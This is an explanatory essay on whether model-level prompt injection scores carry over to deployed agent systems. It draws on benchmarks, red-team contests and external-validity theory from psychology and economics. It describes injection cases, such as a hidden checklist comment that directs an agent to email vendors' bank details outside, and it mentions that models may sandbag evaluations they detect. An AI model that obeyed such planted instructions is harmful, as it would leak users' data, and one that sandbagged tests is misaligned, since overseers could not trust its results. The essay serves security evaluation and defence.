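# Do model-level prompt injection results predict the behavior of deployed agent systems?

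## What is the difference between testing a model and testing an agent?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude. The attacker writes text meant to make the system follow the attacker's instructions. Sometimes the attacker types this text straight into the prompt. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants it in an email, web page or file that the system reads while doing a task for someone else. Security researchers call the planted text the payload. The entry point is the channel that carries it to the model.

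Model developers publish scores for how well their models resist prompt injection, and many of these scores come from feeding payloads directly to a model and looking at what it writes next. But companies usually deploy agents, in which a model works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until it finishes a task. How well a model's score predicts an agent's behavior depends partly on what the test ran.

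### A checklist with a hidden instruction

*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) describes a typical case. A user asks an agent to open the company's checklist for new vendors and confirm that each vendor is in the database. The checklist contains an HTML comment, which a human reader does not see. According to the comment, the compliance department has changed the workflow, and the agent must now query the database for the vendors' names and bank accounts and email the results to an outside address before updating anything. An agent that follows these instructions emails out the banking data, and the user sees a completed checklist.

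The theft takes several turns of the loop, which *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks down into steps. The loop starts with the scaffold, the software around the model that builds its context, runs its tools, keeps its memory and enforces permissions. (Many developers call this the "harness". Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the prompts and tool descriptions and "harness" for the code that runs the loop.) The scaffold sends the model the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a list of available tools. The model cannot open the checklist file itself, so it replies with a structured request that names the tool to run and its arguments. The scaffold runs the tool, adds the text of the checklist, including the comment, to the context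 and calls the model again.

In this second call, the context contains both the user's request and the attacker's comment. Separators mark where each piece came from, but as Wang and colleagues explain, the model processes the whole context as a single sequence, and nothing in it isolates trusted from untrusted input. The model may respond with a harmless query that checks whether the vendors exist, or with a query for their bank accounts. If the scaffold runs the bank account query, the account numbers enter the context, and a third call can produce the email. The attack therefore succeeds only if the model goes wrong at least twice and the scaffold carries out both requests.

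Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats an agent evaluation as an evaluation of the harness and the model working together. A test of the model alone measures the model's output at one point in the agent's loop.

### Four kinds of test

Tests differ in how much of the loop they run. It helps to put them on a scale of completeness.

| Kind of test | What is real | What is simulated or missing | What counts as success for the attacker |
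|---|---|---|---|
| Single prepared call | The model and its next output | The agent's past, the tool result, nearly all that follows | The output requests the attacker's action |
| Replayed transcript | The model, sometimes also its own earlier turns | A live environment; the past is frozen | The next turn contains the attacker's action |
| Live agent in a sandbox | The whole loop, with tools that change something | The user, the data, the outside world | The environment ends in the state the attacker wanted |
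| Shipped product | The product's own scaffold and safeguards | The attacker, and usually the victim | The attacker reaches the goal in spite of the safeguards |

Tests that use single prepared calls or replayed transcripts are model-level. Sandbox tests and tests of shipped products are system-level because they run an agent from the user's request to the end of the task.

Early work on defenses mostly joined an instruction to a piece of text and passed both to the model. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) brought this design closer to agents. It pairs each of 17 user requests, which all need a tool that fetches outside content, with each of 62 attacker instructions, for a total of 1,054 cases. Of the attacker instructions, 30 are for direct harm, such as unlocking a front door, and 32 are for stealing data. In one case, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and a review contains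 an order to book an appointment. Zhan and colleagues write the context for every case as if the agent had already called the right tool and received the poisoned result, then check its next action. A direct harm attack succeeds if the model calls the attacker's tool. In data theft cases, GPT-4 then invents the stolen records, and the model must also send them to the attacker. The paper reports results for 30 "agents", and their prompts are formatted like an agent's, but no real tool runs.

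A test can also give the model a longer history by replaying a transcript. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest with 41 scenarios. In each, the model receives the history of a half-finished job, with the contestant's payload in the last piece of outside data, and then acts for one turn. That turn can include several rounds of tool calls, so the contest is slightly closer to testing an agent than a bare replay is. In the tool-use scenarios, prepared responses or a second language model supply the tool results.

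In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) test a single turn that follows a history the model produced itself. For each of 100 scenarios, they run the model until it makes the expected series of tool calls, then insert a payload into the final tool result and score the model's next turn. The attacker's goals are deliberately harmless, such as logging somebody's vital signs after the model has booked a tutoring session, so a model cannot pass merely by recognizing danger. But because the model is always given the poisoned text and the test ends after one turn, the results don't show whether an agent would have reached that text on its own or what it would have done in later steps.

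*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) runs the full agent loop in four simulated environments (an office workspace, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank), with 74 tools that read and change a stored state. It has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and pairing every task with every goal in the same environment yields 629 security cases. The agent has to choose its own tools and complete the user's task, and the injections are placed where the task requires it to look, such as the body of an email. At the end, ordinary code inspects the environment and checks, for example, whether money was transferred. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because a good enough injection might hijack the judge as well.

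They also score usefulness, since an agent that does nothing is perfectly secure. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent solves with no attack present. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it solves the user's task without doing anything the attacker wanted. These scores also help in interpreting the attack results. In the 2024 experiments, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and a likely reason is that weak models failed at the attacker's task even when the injection had worked on them. AgentDojo counts such a failure as a failed attack, while InjecAgent's main score excludes unusable outputs, so the same weak model could look safe on AgentDojo and vulnerable on InjecAgent.

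Both benchmarks are now mostly of historical interest as measures of frontier models. Kurakin and colleagues date the saturation of the fixed payloads to mid-2025. Researchers still use the benchmarks' designs, though. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compares 13 models on AgentDojo's four suites, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes an expanded version of AgentDojo with over 900 combinations of tasks. Newer sandboxes more closely resemble a real computer. In *INFUSE* (2026), an agent works at a terminal inside an isolated container with restricted network access, any defense under study stays on throughout, and a program examines the container before it shuts down.

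Some tests cover the whole product that people install. Anthropic tested its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, in three conditions: the model alone, the model with the safeguards of the original launch, and the model with improved safeguards. A safeguard is a protection outside the model's own training, such as a filter, a permission check or a confirmation step. Anthropic used an adaptive attack, a program that tries and combines many known techniques and adjusts to the target's responses. VentureBeat later reported figures for the company's browser agent from the May 2026 system card (the developer's report on a model's tests) for Claude Opus 4.8. With the model reasoning before it answered, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The model was the same in both conditions, so a buyer who saw only one figure would judge the product very differently depending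 on which it was. These are a vendor's tests of its own product against its own attacker, and criminals may do better or worse.

### What goes into an attack success rate

Nearly all these tests report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Testers choose what counts as an attempt and what counts as achieving the goal.

The success rate in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran depends on the denominator. Contestants held 271,588 chats with the models, submitted 67,634 of them for judging, and succeeded 8,648 times. Dziemian and colleagues divide by chats, which gives 3.2%. Dividing by submissions would give 12.8%. For the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, they report that 0.5% of attempts worked, and also that at least one contestant broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. The first figure measures how often a random attempt works,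 and the second measures the share of scenarios in which a crowd of determined people can find a successful attack.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Anthropic calls the same quantity pass@k when describing ordinary tasks. Measured success rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts. For Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without safeguards, VentureBeat reported a success rate of 17.8% on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If p were 17.8% in every scenario, the formula would pass 99% at the 24th attempt. The difference probably arises because p varies between scenarios, with attacks succeeding almost immediately in some and failing all 200 times in about a fifth. The average single-attempt rate hides this variation, so it can't be used to calculate the 200-attempt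 rate.

Testers must also define what counts as a successful attack. In InjecAgent's data-theft cases, the older model Claude-2 fetched the private data 26.5% of the time but sent it only 14.8% of the time. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) points out that WASP, a benchmark for web agents, separates such partial progress from completion of the attacker's goal. In most scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues also required that the final answer give the user no sign of the attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in roughly 16% of attempts but concealed the attack in only about half of those, so its published success rate is 8.5%. Kurakin and colleagues give partial credit for calling the right tool and for each correct argument, but they count only a near-perfect match as a success.

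System-level tests can check the state of the world instead of relying on what the model says. In Anthropic's example, an agent says it has booked a flight, and the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. These checks can still go wrong. Shaw got 21.7% when the scorer looked only at which tool the agent used, and 1.2% from the same recordings when it also looked at what the agent used the tool for.

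### What a score might predict

Suppose a company wants to deploy the checklist agent and has a model-level score for the model inside it. The company might hope to learn four different things from that score.

A tester might only want to know whether an attack is possible. One success is enough to show this for a model, and attacks succeeded at least once against each of the 13 models in the contest. But a success against the model doesn't show that the attack would work on an agent, because the payload must also reach the model's context and the scaffold must carry out what the model requests.

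If the company is choosing between models, it needs to know how they rank. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes figures from July 2026 showing that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if all these rates are wrong for the company's agent, the ranking could still be right, provided that the scaffold does not help one model much more than another.

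To estimate its losses, the company needs to know how many poisoned checklists in a thousand would expose the vendors' bank details. But Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading their percentages as measures of security in real deployments. Their contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which is seldom true of real attackers. They also spread their effort unevenly across models and strategies.

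The most demanding prediction is that the success rate will stay below a limit, say one in 10,000 attempts. Even a long run of failed attempts is weak evidence for that. If 6,000 independent attempts all fail, the true rate could still be as high as one in 2,000 at the usual 95% confidence level, and this bound holds only if future attempts resemble past ones. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) doubts that they will. Commenting on a case with 6,000 failed attempts, he wrote that they offer no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach, and he still advises against deploying a system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

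## What does it mean for a test result to carry over to another setting?

All four predictions go beyond the cases that the tester ran. Education researchers and psychologists have studied this kind of inference since at least the 1950s, because they also run small experiments in one place and want to know what would happen elsewhere. Most of their theory applies to prompt injection tests without much change. It works less well when attackers can look for a system's weak points, a problem that classroom experiments don't have.

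### Internal and external validity

The distinction between internal and external validity goes back to a 1957 paper by the psychologist Donald Campbell. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, which he wrote with Stanley in 1963, expanded on it. An experiment is internally valid if the treatment made the difference in that experiment. External validity concerns which other populations, settings, treatments and measurements the effect would hold for. Campbell and Stanley called internal validity the "sine qua non", since nobody can interpret an experiment without it, and thought the question of external validity was "never completely answerable".

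In an injection test, the treatment is the planted payload, and the effect is the change in what the model does. If the checklist agent emails bank details to an outside address, the tester can attribute this to the payload only if the agent would not have done it after reading a clean checklist. Testers can usually assume this, so they can use the attack success rate to measure the effect. The assumption is less safe when the attacker's goal resembles ordinary work. An agent that checks vendors will query the vendor database anyway, so a tester who counts such queries as successful attacks should also run the tasks without a payload.

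Campbell and Stanley's list of threats to external validity includes the effect of the experimental setting itself, which can make people respond to a treatment differently than they would in ordinary life. Language models may also behave differently when tested. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect. A model that recognizes an injection test might instead be more careful than it would be in deployment.

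### What can differ between a test and a deployment

"Another setting" covers several kinds of change. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) uses a scheme from the psychologist Lee Cronbach, who divided every experiment into units (usually people), treatments, observations and settings. He wrote "utos" for the instances the experimenter sampled, "UTOS" for the wider domain the experimenter's question is about, and "\*UTOS" for units, treatments, variables and settings not observed in the study.

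One of their examples is a 1976 experiment by Fortin and Kirouac at a single hospital in Montreal. Nurses gave patients a short course and a tour of the hospital before surgery, and the researchers measured recovery in ten ways. Those patients, nurses, measures and wards are the utos. The UTOS is something like patient education and recovery in hospitals generally. A hospital director in another country who wants to replace the nurses with a video is asking about *UTOS. We can divide an injection test the same way.

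| Element | Surgery experiment | Injection test | A change that could alter the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Patients awaiting surgery | The model, in a particular version | The developer releases an update |
| Treatment | A short course and a tour | The payload and its entry point | An attacker rewrites the payload or hides it somewhere else |
| Outcome | Painkillers used, daily activities | The harm that the scorer counts | The test counts data fetched, but the company fears data sent |
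| Setting | One hospital in Montreal | The agent and its task | The company's scaffold builds the context differently |

A difference between the test and the deployment matters only if the effect depends on it, which is why Shadish and colleagues describe threats to external validity as interactions. They mention a program for drug abusers that worked in rural areas but failed in cities, perhaps because drugs are easier to get in cities. The deployed checklist agent will differ from any test agent in many ways, such as the company's name in its instructions. Most of these differences probably don't affect whether an attack works, but it is hard to know which ones do.

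An effect can also have the same size in two places for different reasons. Shadish and colleagues imagine an insurance program that lowers costs in nonprofit hospitals by cutting middle managers, and in for-profit hospitals by cutting services to patients. Similarly, two companies' agents might both resist 99% of attacks, one because its model ignores the payload and the other because a permission check stops it from sending an email. If both companies then relax their agents' permissions, only the second agent becomes much easier to attack.

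Test results can go out of date when the model version changes. Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, treats "temporal validity" as a form of external validity and argues that when the objects of study change quickly, outdated knowledge can be a large source of error. He was writing about social science in the age of the internet, but a company that replaces its model every few months has the same problem with last year's robustness scores.

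Cronbach argued that most questions about external validity come up after a study is over, when it is too late to add the missing cases. Some scientists reply that they should answer only for the questions they studied, but Shadish and colleagues side with Cronbach because both science and policy need answers about cases that nobody has studied yet. They think such extrapolation is usually reasonable because only some features change. For example, if an anti-smoking program worked in private companies, someone might try it in public offices, where the program and most traits of the smokers are the same. They could not think of a plausible practical case in which every feature changed at once. A buyer comes fairly close to that case when applying a published injection score to a new agent, because the payloads, the harm, the scaffold and the tasks all differ, and often the model's version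 does too.

### Does the score measure robustness at all?

A buyer should first ask what a score measures, and then whether it carries over. Construct validity is the degree to which the particulars of a study represent the general concepts the researcher uses to describe them. As Shadish and colleagues point out, psychotherapists usually care about a client's answers to the 21 items of the Beck Depression Inventory only because they want to know whether the client is depressed.

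The previous section described two problems of this kind. A weak model can appear robust on AgentDojo because it is incompetent, and one of Shaw's scorers counted a tool call as an attack whatever the agent used the tool for. Both counts were accurate, but they did not necessarily measure "robustness" or "attack success".

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat a reported attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability is defined only if a threat model specifies which responses count as success, how often attackers pursue each goal, and under what conditions they work, including their resources and information. The paper's running example is jailbreaking, in which someone rewrites a harmful request so that a model complies with it, but the argument applies equally to injection.

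Chouldechova and colleagues then give two conditions that together justify comparing rates. The underlying probabilities must be worth comparing, and each reported rate must be a valid measurement of its probability. As an example that fails the first condition, they imagine a medical trial that compares three-year survival on the standard treatment with two-year survival on a new one. That comparison would be flawed however large the sample. Comparing one model's success rate on a single attempt with another model's rate after 200 attempts is the same mistake.

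A definition can be precise without being useful. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a tester could define undesirable behavior as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly.

Kaur, who works at the research lab of a security vendor, adds that a high success rate is poor evidence if it would be just as high against a safe model. Suppose an attack procedure succeeds 90% of the time against vulnerable models and 10% of the time against safe ones. A single failure then cuts the odds that the model is vulnerable by a factor of nine, since the procedure fails with probability 0.1 against a vulnerable model and 0.9 against a safe one. If it succeeds 90% of the time against both, a failure is no evidence about whether the model is vulnerable. Testers seldom know these two rates, but the argument still gives them a reason to try new attacks on models already known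 to be weak or strong.

Whether a flaw in a test is a problem of measurement or of external validity can depend on what the tester claims. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) makes this point about limits on how much text an agent may process. If the agent in an injection test often hits such a limit before it opens the poisoned file, the low attack success rate is misleading as a measure of the model's robustness. The rate is still correct for that model with that scaffold and limit, but a company that gives its agent a higher limit can't rely on it.

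A test can have either construct validity or external validity without the other. It may measure resistance to poisoned tool outputs extremely well without showing anything about resistance to poisoned tool descriptions (the texts that describe each tool to the model). A tester may also mistake a model's incompetence for robustness but still predict correctly that attacks will fail in other agents that use the same model, because it is too weak to carry out the attacker's task there too.

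### Predicting the order and predicting the rate

Shadish and colleagues usually count a causal effect as carrying over to another setting if its direction stays the same, even if its size changes. They think few causal relationships in the social world would qualify if the size had to stay constant. They prefer the looser standard partly because, in many collections of studies, the effect keeps its sign while its size varies a lot. They also have a practical reason, which is that a government often has to adopt one policy for a whole country and mainly needs to know that it won't backfire in some places. They make an exception when small differences have large consequences, as when the outcome is death.

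*Elements of External Validity*, by the political scientists Naoki Egami and Erin Hartman, turns this distinction into a formal method. It separates generalizing the size of an effect from generalizing its sign across four dimensions that match the rows of the table above: populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts. Generalizing the size requires strong assumptions, for example that the treatment changes the outcome measured in the experiment exactly as much as it changes the outcome of real interest. Generalizing the sign requires only enough variation in the experiment that the effect of interest lies between the smallest and largest effects observed. If so, and all the observed effects are positive, the effect of interest must be positive too.

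One of their examples is an experiment in Zimbabwe on whether fear makes opposition supporters less willing to dissent. For ethical and practical reasons, the experimenter could not measure risky acts such as going to opposition meetings, so she measured whether people would wear a wristband with a pro-democracy slogan and asked about hypothetical acts of varying risk. The results support a conclusion about real dissent only if fear's effect on real dissent falls within the range of its effects on those measures. Injection tests that use harmless goals, such as those by Kurakin and colleagues, rely on a similar assumption about harmful goals.

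When a company chooses between two models, it needs to know the difference between their attack success rates, and the sign of that difference gives the order of the models. Suppose model A has a lower rate than model B for every combination of entry point, payload type and task in a broad test. Then A also has the lower average rate under any mixture of those conditions, as long as the mixture is the same for both models, so the company doesn't need to know the mixture. It does need to know the mixture if the order of the models varies between conditions. Even a stable ranking can't show that the better model's rate is below one in 10,000, because that requires an estimate of the rate itself.

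### Reweighting a score

Much of the writing on external validity lists things that might go wrong. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because listing threats looks prudent while stating assumptions invites criticism. Pearl and Bareinboim instead look for "licensing assumptions", conditions under which a researcher can carry a result from one population to another. A causal effect is transportable if the researcher can calculate it for the new population from the original experiment and ordinary observations of that population.

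Their simplest example is a randomized trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of a treatment in each age group. Researchers want to know the average effect in New York, where people are older. If people of the same age respond the same way in both cities, the researchers don't need a second trial. They can multiply the Los Angeles effect for each age group by that group's share of New York's population and add up the results.

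For prompt injection, the entry point or some other condition s takes the place of age:

deployed rate = Σₛ P(success | model, s) × deployed share of s

The first factor comes from the test. The second is the share of attacks on the deployed agent that occur under condition s.

In an invented example, attacks that place the payload in a tool output succeed 2% of the time against model X and 20% against model Y. Attacks that place it in a tool description succeed 60% of the time against X and 5% against Y. A benchmark that uses only tool outputs makes X look ten times safer. But if attackers of the deployed agent use descriptions 30% of the time and outputs the other 70%, attacks succeed more often against X (0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 60% = 19.4%) than against Y (0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 5% = 15.5%).

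| Share of attacks through tool descriptions | Success rate against X | Success rate against Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 20.0% |
| 10% | 7.8% | 18.5% |
| 25% | 16.5% | 16.3% |
| 30% | 19.4% | 15.5% |
| 100% | 60.0% | 5.0% |

If d is the share of attacks through descriptions, X's rate is 2% + 58% × d and Y's is 20% − 15% × d. The two rates are equal when d is 18/73, or just under 25%. To choose correctly, the company only needs to know whether d is above or below that point. To predict the rate itself, it needs a much better estimate of d, because each additional percentage point of d adds 0.58 points to X's rate. These numbers are made up to show the arithmetic. A later section covers how much real models differ between entry points.

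The formula's most important assumption is that within each condition, attacks succeed as often against the deployed agent as they did in the test. Pearl and Bareinboim show how this can fail with an example that uses language skill in place of age. Language skill has no effect of its own in the example, but it varies with age. If New Yorkers learn the language earlier, a New Yorker with a given skill level is probably younger than an equally skilled person in Los Angeles, and so responds differently to the treatment. Reweighting by language skill would then give the wrong answer. Grouping attacks under the label "tool output" may cause the same problem. In a test, the label might mean a short database record, and in the deployed agent, a long web page. If length affects the model's response, attacks through tool output will succeed at different rates in the two settings.

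The test must also cover every condition that occurs in deployment. If it includes both tool outputs and tool descriptions but in the wrong proportions, the company can reweight the results. But a test of tool outputs alone provides no rate for descriptions, so the company must run more tests or assume that the missing rate is similar to a known one. For model X, that assumption would be a serious mistake.

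The deployed shares are also hard to measure. A hospital can look up its patients' ages, but a company usually sees only the attacks it detects, and it may detect some kinds more easily than others. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes the general point that specifying a distribution does not show that future interactions will follow it, because a language model's inputs depend on users' choices, the model's own responses, the interface and the workflow. Even ordinary use can therefore shift the shares.

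Finally, people may change what a score means by acting on it. Pearl and Bareinboim discuss cholesterol as a stand-in for heart disease. Once a trial shows that cholesterol predicts the disease, drug makers rush to sell products that lower cholesterol. The old results can still help if only cholesterol's response to treatment has changed. But if a developer trains a model to recognize a benchmark's payloads, its score may improve much more than its resistance to new ones, in which case the score no longer predicts resistance as it did before.

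Researchers have begun to try these methods in software engineering. *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods* (2026) applies two of them to an experiment on whether AI helps people find defects, with years of experience taking the place of age. The data are simulated, so the example can show whether the methods recover a known effect, but not whether their assumptions hold in real software teams.

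### When the attacker chooses the condition

The reweighting formula takes each group's share of the new population as given. In Pearl and Bareinboim's example, the Los Angeles trial did not affect the ages of New Yorkers. In security, the shares depend on what attackers decide to do, and attackers have a reason to prefer whatever works.

Suppose only 10% of attacks currently come through tool descriptions. The company calculates that 7.8% of attacks would succeed against X and 18.5% against Y, so it installs X. Attackers then discover that tool descriptions work far better than tool outputs against this agent, and most of them switch. If 90% of attacks now come through descriptions, 54.2% succeed. The company's estimate was correct for the attacks it had seen, but its choice of model gave attackers a reason to change them. If it had installed Y, attackers could have succeeded at most 20%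 of the time, by using tool outputs.

Against an attacker who knows the agent's weak points, the relevant number is therefore the maximum:

worst-case rate = maxₛ P(success | model, s), over the conditions s that the attacker can reach

The maximum success rate is 60% for X and 20% for Y, so Y is the safer choice whatever the current shares are. The maximum may understate the risk, since an attacker can use both routes. If the two attempts succeed independently, the chance that at least one works is 60.8% against X and 24% against Y.

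The better choice of model depends largely on where an attacker can place instructions. If the company writes all of its tool descriptions and nobody outside can edit them, an attacker can only use tool outputs, and X is the better model at 2% against Y's 20%. A company that installs tools from strangers should choose Y. Both companies could use the same test results, but they would need separate scores for tool descriptions and tool outputs instead of a single overall score.

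Statisticians have also studied external validity over worst-case subpopulations, in a 2022 paper cited by *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*. But the people in an unfavorable subpopulation of a medical or social study don't usually search for the study's weak points, whereas an attacker does.

The reweighted average is better than the maximum for estimating losses from bulk attacks. Someone who plants the same payload on thousands of web pages may not know which models will read it, and has little reason to adapt it to one company's agent. Targeted attackers may lack the time or access to find the best route, and their success rate will then fall somewhere between the average and the maximum. The choice between the two formulas depends on which attackers the company expects, so Chouldechova and colleagues' demand for an explicit threat model applies here.

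Adding a missing condition to a test can raise or lower the average rate, but it cannot lower the maximum. If the rates within each condition carry over, the highest rate in a test is a lower limit on the worst-case rate of any agent in which attackers can reach the same condition. It is an upper limit only if the test covers everything within the attacker's reach, including payloads that nobody has written yet.

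## How often do laboratory results hold in the field in other sciences?

A theory of external validity can list the ways a result might fail in a new setting, but it doesn't give the failure rate. Psychologists and economists have tried to estimate that rate by comparing laboratory and field results on the same questions. Effects that are large in the laboratory are usually large in the field too, but their exact sizes often differ, and some effects reverse.

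### Psychology

Experiments on aggression show why people doubt laboratory results. Assault usually involves people who know each other, and someone gets hurt. In an experiment lasting less than an hour, a student may choose how loud a noise to play to a stranger.

In 1999, the psychologists Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman compared laboratory and field effects using 21 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies. They extracted 38 pairs of average effect sizes, each with one from the laboratory and one from the field. The correlation between the two was 0.73, where 1 would mean that the pairs fall exactly on a rising straight line and 0 that there is no linear relationship. They concluded that the psychological laboratory was doing quite well.

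*Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (Mitchell, 2012) repeated the comparison with 217 pairs from 82 meta-analyses. It found almost the same correlation, 0.71, without one extreme pair, and 0.64 with it. But in 30 of 215 cases (14%), the effect in the field was the reverse of the effect in the laboratory, so an organization that acted on the laboratory result could have achieved the opposite of what it wanted.

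The overall correlation also hides large differences between kinds of research.

| Laboratory effects | Correlation with field effects | Share that changed sign in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial-organizational psychology (people at work) | 0.89 | 2.8% |
| Social psychology | 0.53 | 26.3% |
| Small effects, all subfields | 0.47 | 22.7% |
| Medium effects, all subfields | 0.56 | 6.1% |
| Large effects, all subfields | 0.83 | 2.6% |

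Without the studies of people at work, the overall correlation falls to 0.55. This is partly because social psychologists studied more small effects, which can change sign more easily. Mitchell also suggests that psychologists who study work have traditionally distrusted laboratory experiments, and may have learned to design better ones as a result. He could not test this with his data.

Even the subfield does not reliably predict how well laboratory results on a particular topic hold in the field. Leadership research reversed the usual pattern. The correlation between laboratory and field results was 0.93 in meta-analyses by social psychologists and 0.63 in those by specialists in work, though these figures come from only seven and ten pairs, respectively. For comparisons between men and women, the correlation was 0.28.

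A high correlation between laboratory and field results across many effects is weak evidence that any one laboratory effect will hold in the field. In Mitchell's data, the average effect, measured as a correlation coefficient, was 0.17 in both settings, and the average difference between settings was 0.01. But the differences had a standard deviation of 0.18, slightly more than the average effect. If all we know is that an effect is 0.17 in the laboratory, a field effect of zero or 0.35 would not be surprising. The overall correlation can still be high because the data include both very weak and very strong effects, and most of the strong ones stay strong.

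Each number in these pairs is also an average over several experiments, which evens out some of their peculiarities, so a single experiment will usually be a worse guide. For the same reason, a tester who finds a correlation of 0.7 between the success of many payloads against a model and against an agent still can't be confident about any one payload.

### Economics

Economists have argued about the same question, particularly over experiments that measure generosity. In a typical one, a participant receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger. In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, Levitt and List (2007) model these choices as depending not just on money but also on how closely other people are watching, the context of the decision, and how the experimenter selects the participants and tasks. All of these can differ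 outside the laboratory.

The model also predicts the direction of some errors. According to Chicago Booth's *The Science of Economics*, Levitt and List expect financial concerns to matter more as the stakes rise. Laboratory experiments usually involve small sums, so they may make people look more generous than they would be with larger sums. Such a biased measurement can still be useful if the direction of the bias is known.

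The economist Colin Camerer disagreed. *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field* (Coppock and Green, 2015) recounts that he examined six close comparisons of laboratory and field studies, along with some looser ones, and found general agreement. He concluded that there was "no replicated evidence" of laboratory data failing to match the central features of field data. But his standard of agreement varied, from effects with the same sign for one pair of studies to similar coefficients for another.

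Coppock and Green applied a single standard to about 80 articles and manuscripts, selecting 12 pairs in which researchers had explicitly matched a laboratory experiment with a field experiment. The outcomes were often hard to compare. In one pair, the laboratory researchers counted how many computer mazes people solved, and the field researchers timed children's races. Because such measures have no common unit, Coppock and Green standardized the effects and compared their laboratory and field rankings using Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Across 21 pairs of effects, the coefficient was 0.73.

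Coppock and Green were cautious about this result because researchers and journals may prefer to report comparisons that come out a certain way, which could inflate the correlation. In an example they invented with eight pairs of experiments, leaving out two pairs raised the laboratory-field correlation from 0.14 to 0.76. Random error can instead lower the correlation. The real studies were small, with a median of about 40 people per condition, and Coppock and Green estimated that without this noise the ordinary correlation would rise from 0.64 to 0.80. In *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, Al-Ubaydli and List replied to Camerer that economists could not draw strong conclusions until they had run more field experiments designed to connect the laboratory and the field.

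Another way to reduce the role of selection is to collect every available estimate of one quantity. *Peer effects on worker output in the laboratory generalize to the field* (Herbst and Mas, 2015) did this for the effect of a productive co-worker on the people nearby. It drew on 11 laboratory studies and 23 field studies, covering jobs as different as picking fruit and working a supermarket checkout. On average, when a co-worker's productivity rises by 10%, a worker's productivity rises by about 1.2%. The laboratory and field averages for this effect differed by about 0.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (P = 0.55).

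This is some of the best evidence that laboratory results can carry over in size as well as direction, but it is less precise than it appears. A difference of 0.04 with that P value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.09 to 0.17, so the data don't rule out a gap as large as the effect itself. The studies also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.16 after allowing for sampling error. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, more than a fifth of them are negative, so a manager who relied on the average could be wrong about a particular warehouse.

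### Nudges in journals and in government

A "nudge" is a small change in how a choice is presented, such as a clearer letter or a reminder, that leaves people's options and financial incentives largely unchanged. Governments have set up teams to run nudges on a large scale. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained the complete trial records of two such teams in the United States and compared 126 of their trials, involving 23 million people, with 26 trials from academic journals. Every trial measured whether people took an action, such as getting vaccinated or enrolling in a savings plan.

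The average nudge raised the share of people who took the encouraged action by 8.7 percentage points in journal studies and 1.4 points in government trials. A policymaker relying on the journals would have correctly expected nudges to work, but would have overestimated their effect about sixfold.

DellaVigna and Linos attribute most of the gap to selective publication. They estimate that trials without a significant result were one-tenth as likely to be written up and published as trials with one. Small samples made this worse. The median published nudge had 484 people in its treatment group, compared with 10,006 in the government trials. A study that small had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was at least 6.3 percentage points.

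By the usual formulas, the measured effect in such a study has to exceed about 4.4 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 1.4 points, any such study that finds a significant increase must overstate it at least threefold, even if the researchers do everything correctly. In the larger government trials, the threshold is about 0.6 points, so a typical effect can be significant without being overstated by chance.

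Correcting for selective publication reduces the journal average to 3.9 points, which closes 60 to 70% of the gap. Most of the remainder comes from differences between the nudges. For example, the academic trials used face-to-face contact more often, while the government teams mostly sent letters and emails. These shares depend on the statistical model. In an earlier version of the paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) wrote that publication bias could account for the entire gap. The government trials were not exact repeats of the academic ones, so the comparison does not measure how much any particular nudge's effect shrank when a government adopted it.

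Practitioners who run nudges predicted the government results better than academics did. When DellaVigna and Linos surveyed both groups, the median practitioner expected an effect of 1.95 points and the median academic expected 4.0.

Similar selection could distort published attack success rates. Researchers have more reason to publish a new attack if it works, and a new defense if attacks fail against it. The first tendency would make published rates too high and the second would make them too low, so a buyer could not correct for both by lowering every rate.

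### Intrusion detection and image recognition

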